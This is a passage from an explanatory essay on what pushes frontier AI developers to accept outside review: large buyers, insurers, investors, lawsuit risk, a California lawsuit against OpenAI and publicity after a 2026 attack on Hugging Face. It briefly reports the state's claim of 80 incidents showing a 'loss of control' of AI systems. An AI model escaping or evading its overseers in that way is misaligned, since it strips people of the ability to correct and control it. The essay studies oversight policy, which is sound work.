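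Large buyers are a more promising source of pressure. Many businesses won't buy a cloud service without a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's security controls, though the law usually doesn't require them to ask for one. This is good evidence that buyers can make an audit normal, but much weaker evidence that the audit prevents harm, since suppliers can shop around for a cheap, undemanding accountant. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their own AI purchases, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence.

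The insurer is too small to dictate terms to a frontier developer, but it can ask for a few things in its contract, such as notice of model changes and of any severe finding by outside reviewers that affects the version it uses. If the developer refuses, the insurer might try again through its trade association or choose another developer that agrees.

Investors have weaker reasons to insist on review. They lose money if a scandal drives away customers, but they may also lose money if the developer delays a launch to fix a flaw. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the company. There is no well-documented case of investors forcing a frontier developer to accept an audit.

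The risk of lawsuits gives companies reasons both for and against review. A company that had its system tested and fixed the flaws can show a court that it was careful. But a company that ignored the flaws a review found is worse off than if it had never had the review, so some managers may choose not to have one. Courts could reduce this problem by also treating a failure to look for obvious flaws as carelessness.

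California's lawsuit against OpenAI may be the biggest test so far. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI announced its four review agreements the same week, but the lawsuit probably didn't cause them, because such contracts take more than a few days to negotiate. The case could still matter a great deal if it reveals which warnings OpenAI received from reviewers and what it did about them.

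Publicity has the best record in 2026. Within four months of the Hugging Face attack becoming public, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outsiders work inside the company, though the law required neither to do so. Fear of regulation and pressure from their own staff may also have contributed. This is evidence that pressure gets companies to admit reviewers, but the evidence that it gets them to fix what reviewers find still comes mainly from the factories in Gujarat, where the worst polluters cleaned up because they expected the regulator to shut them down.
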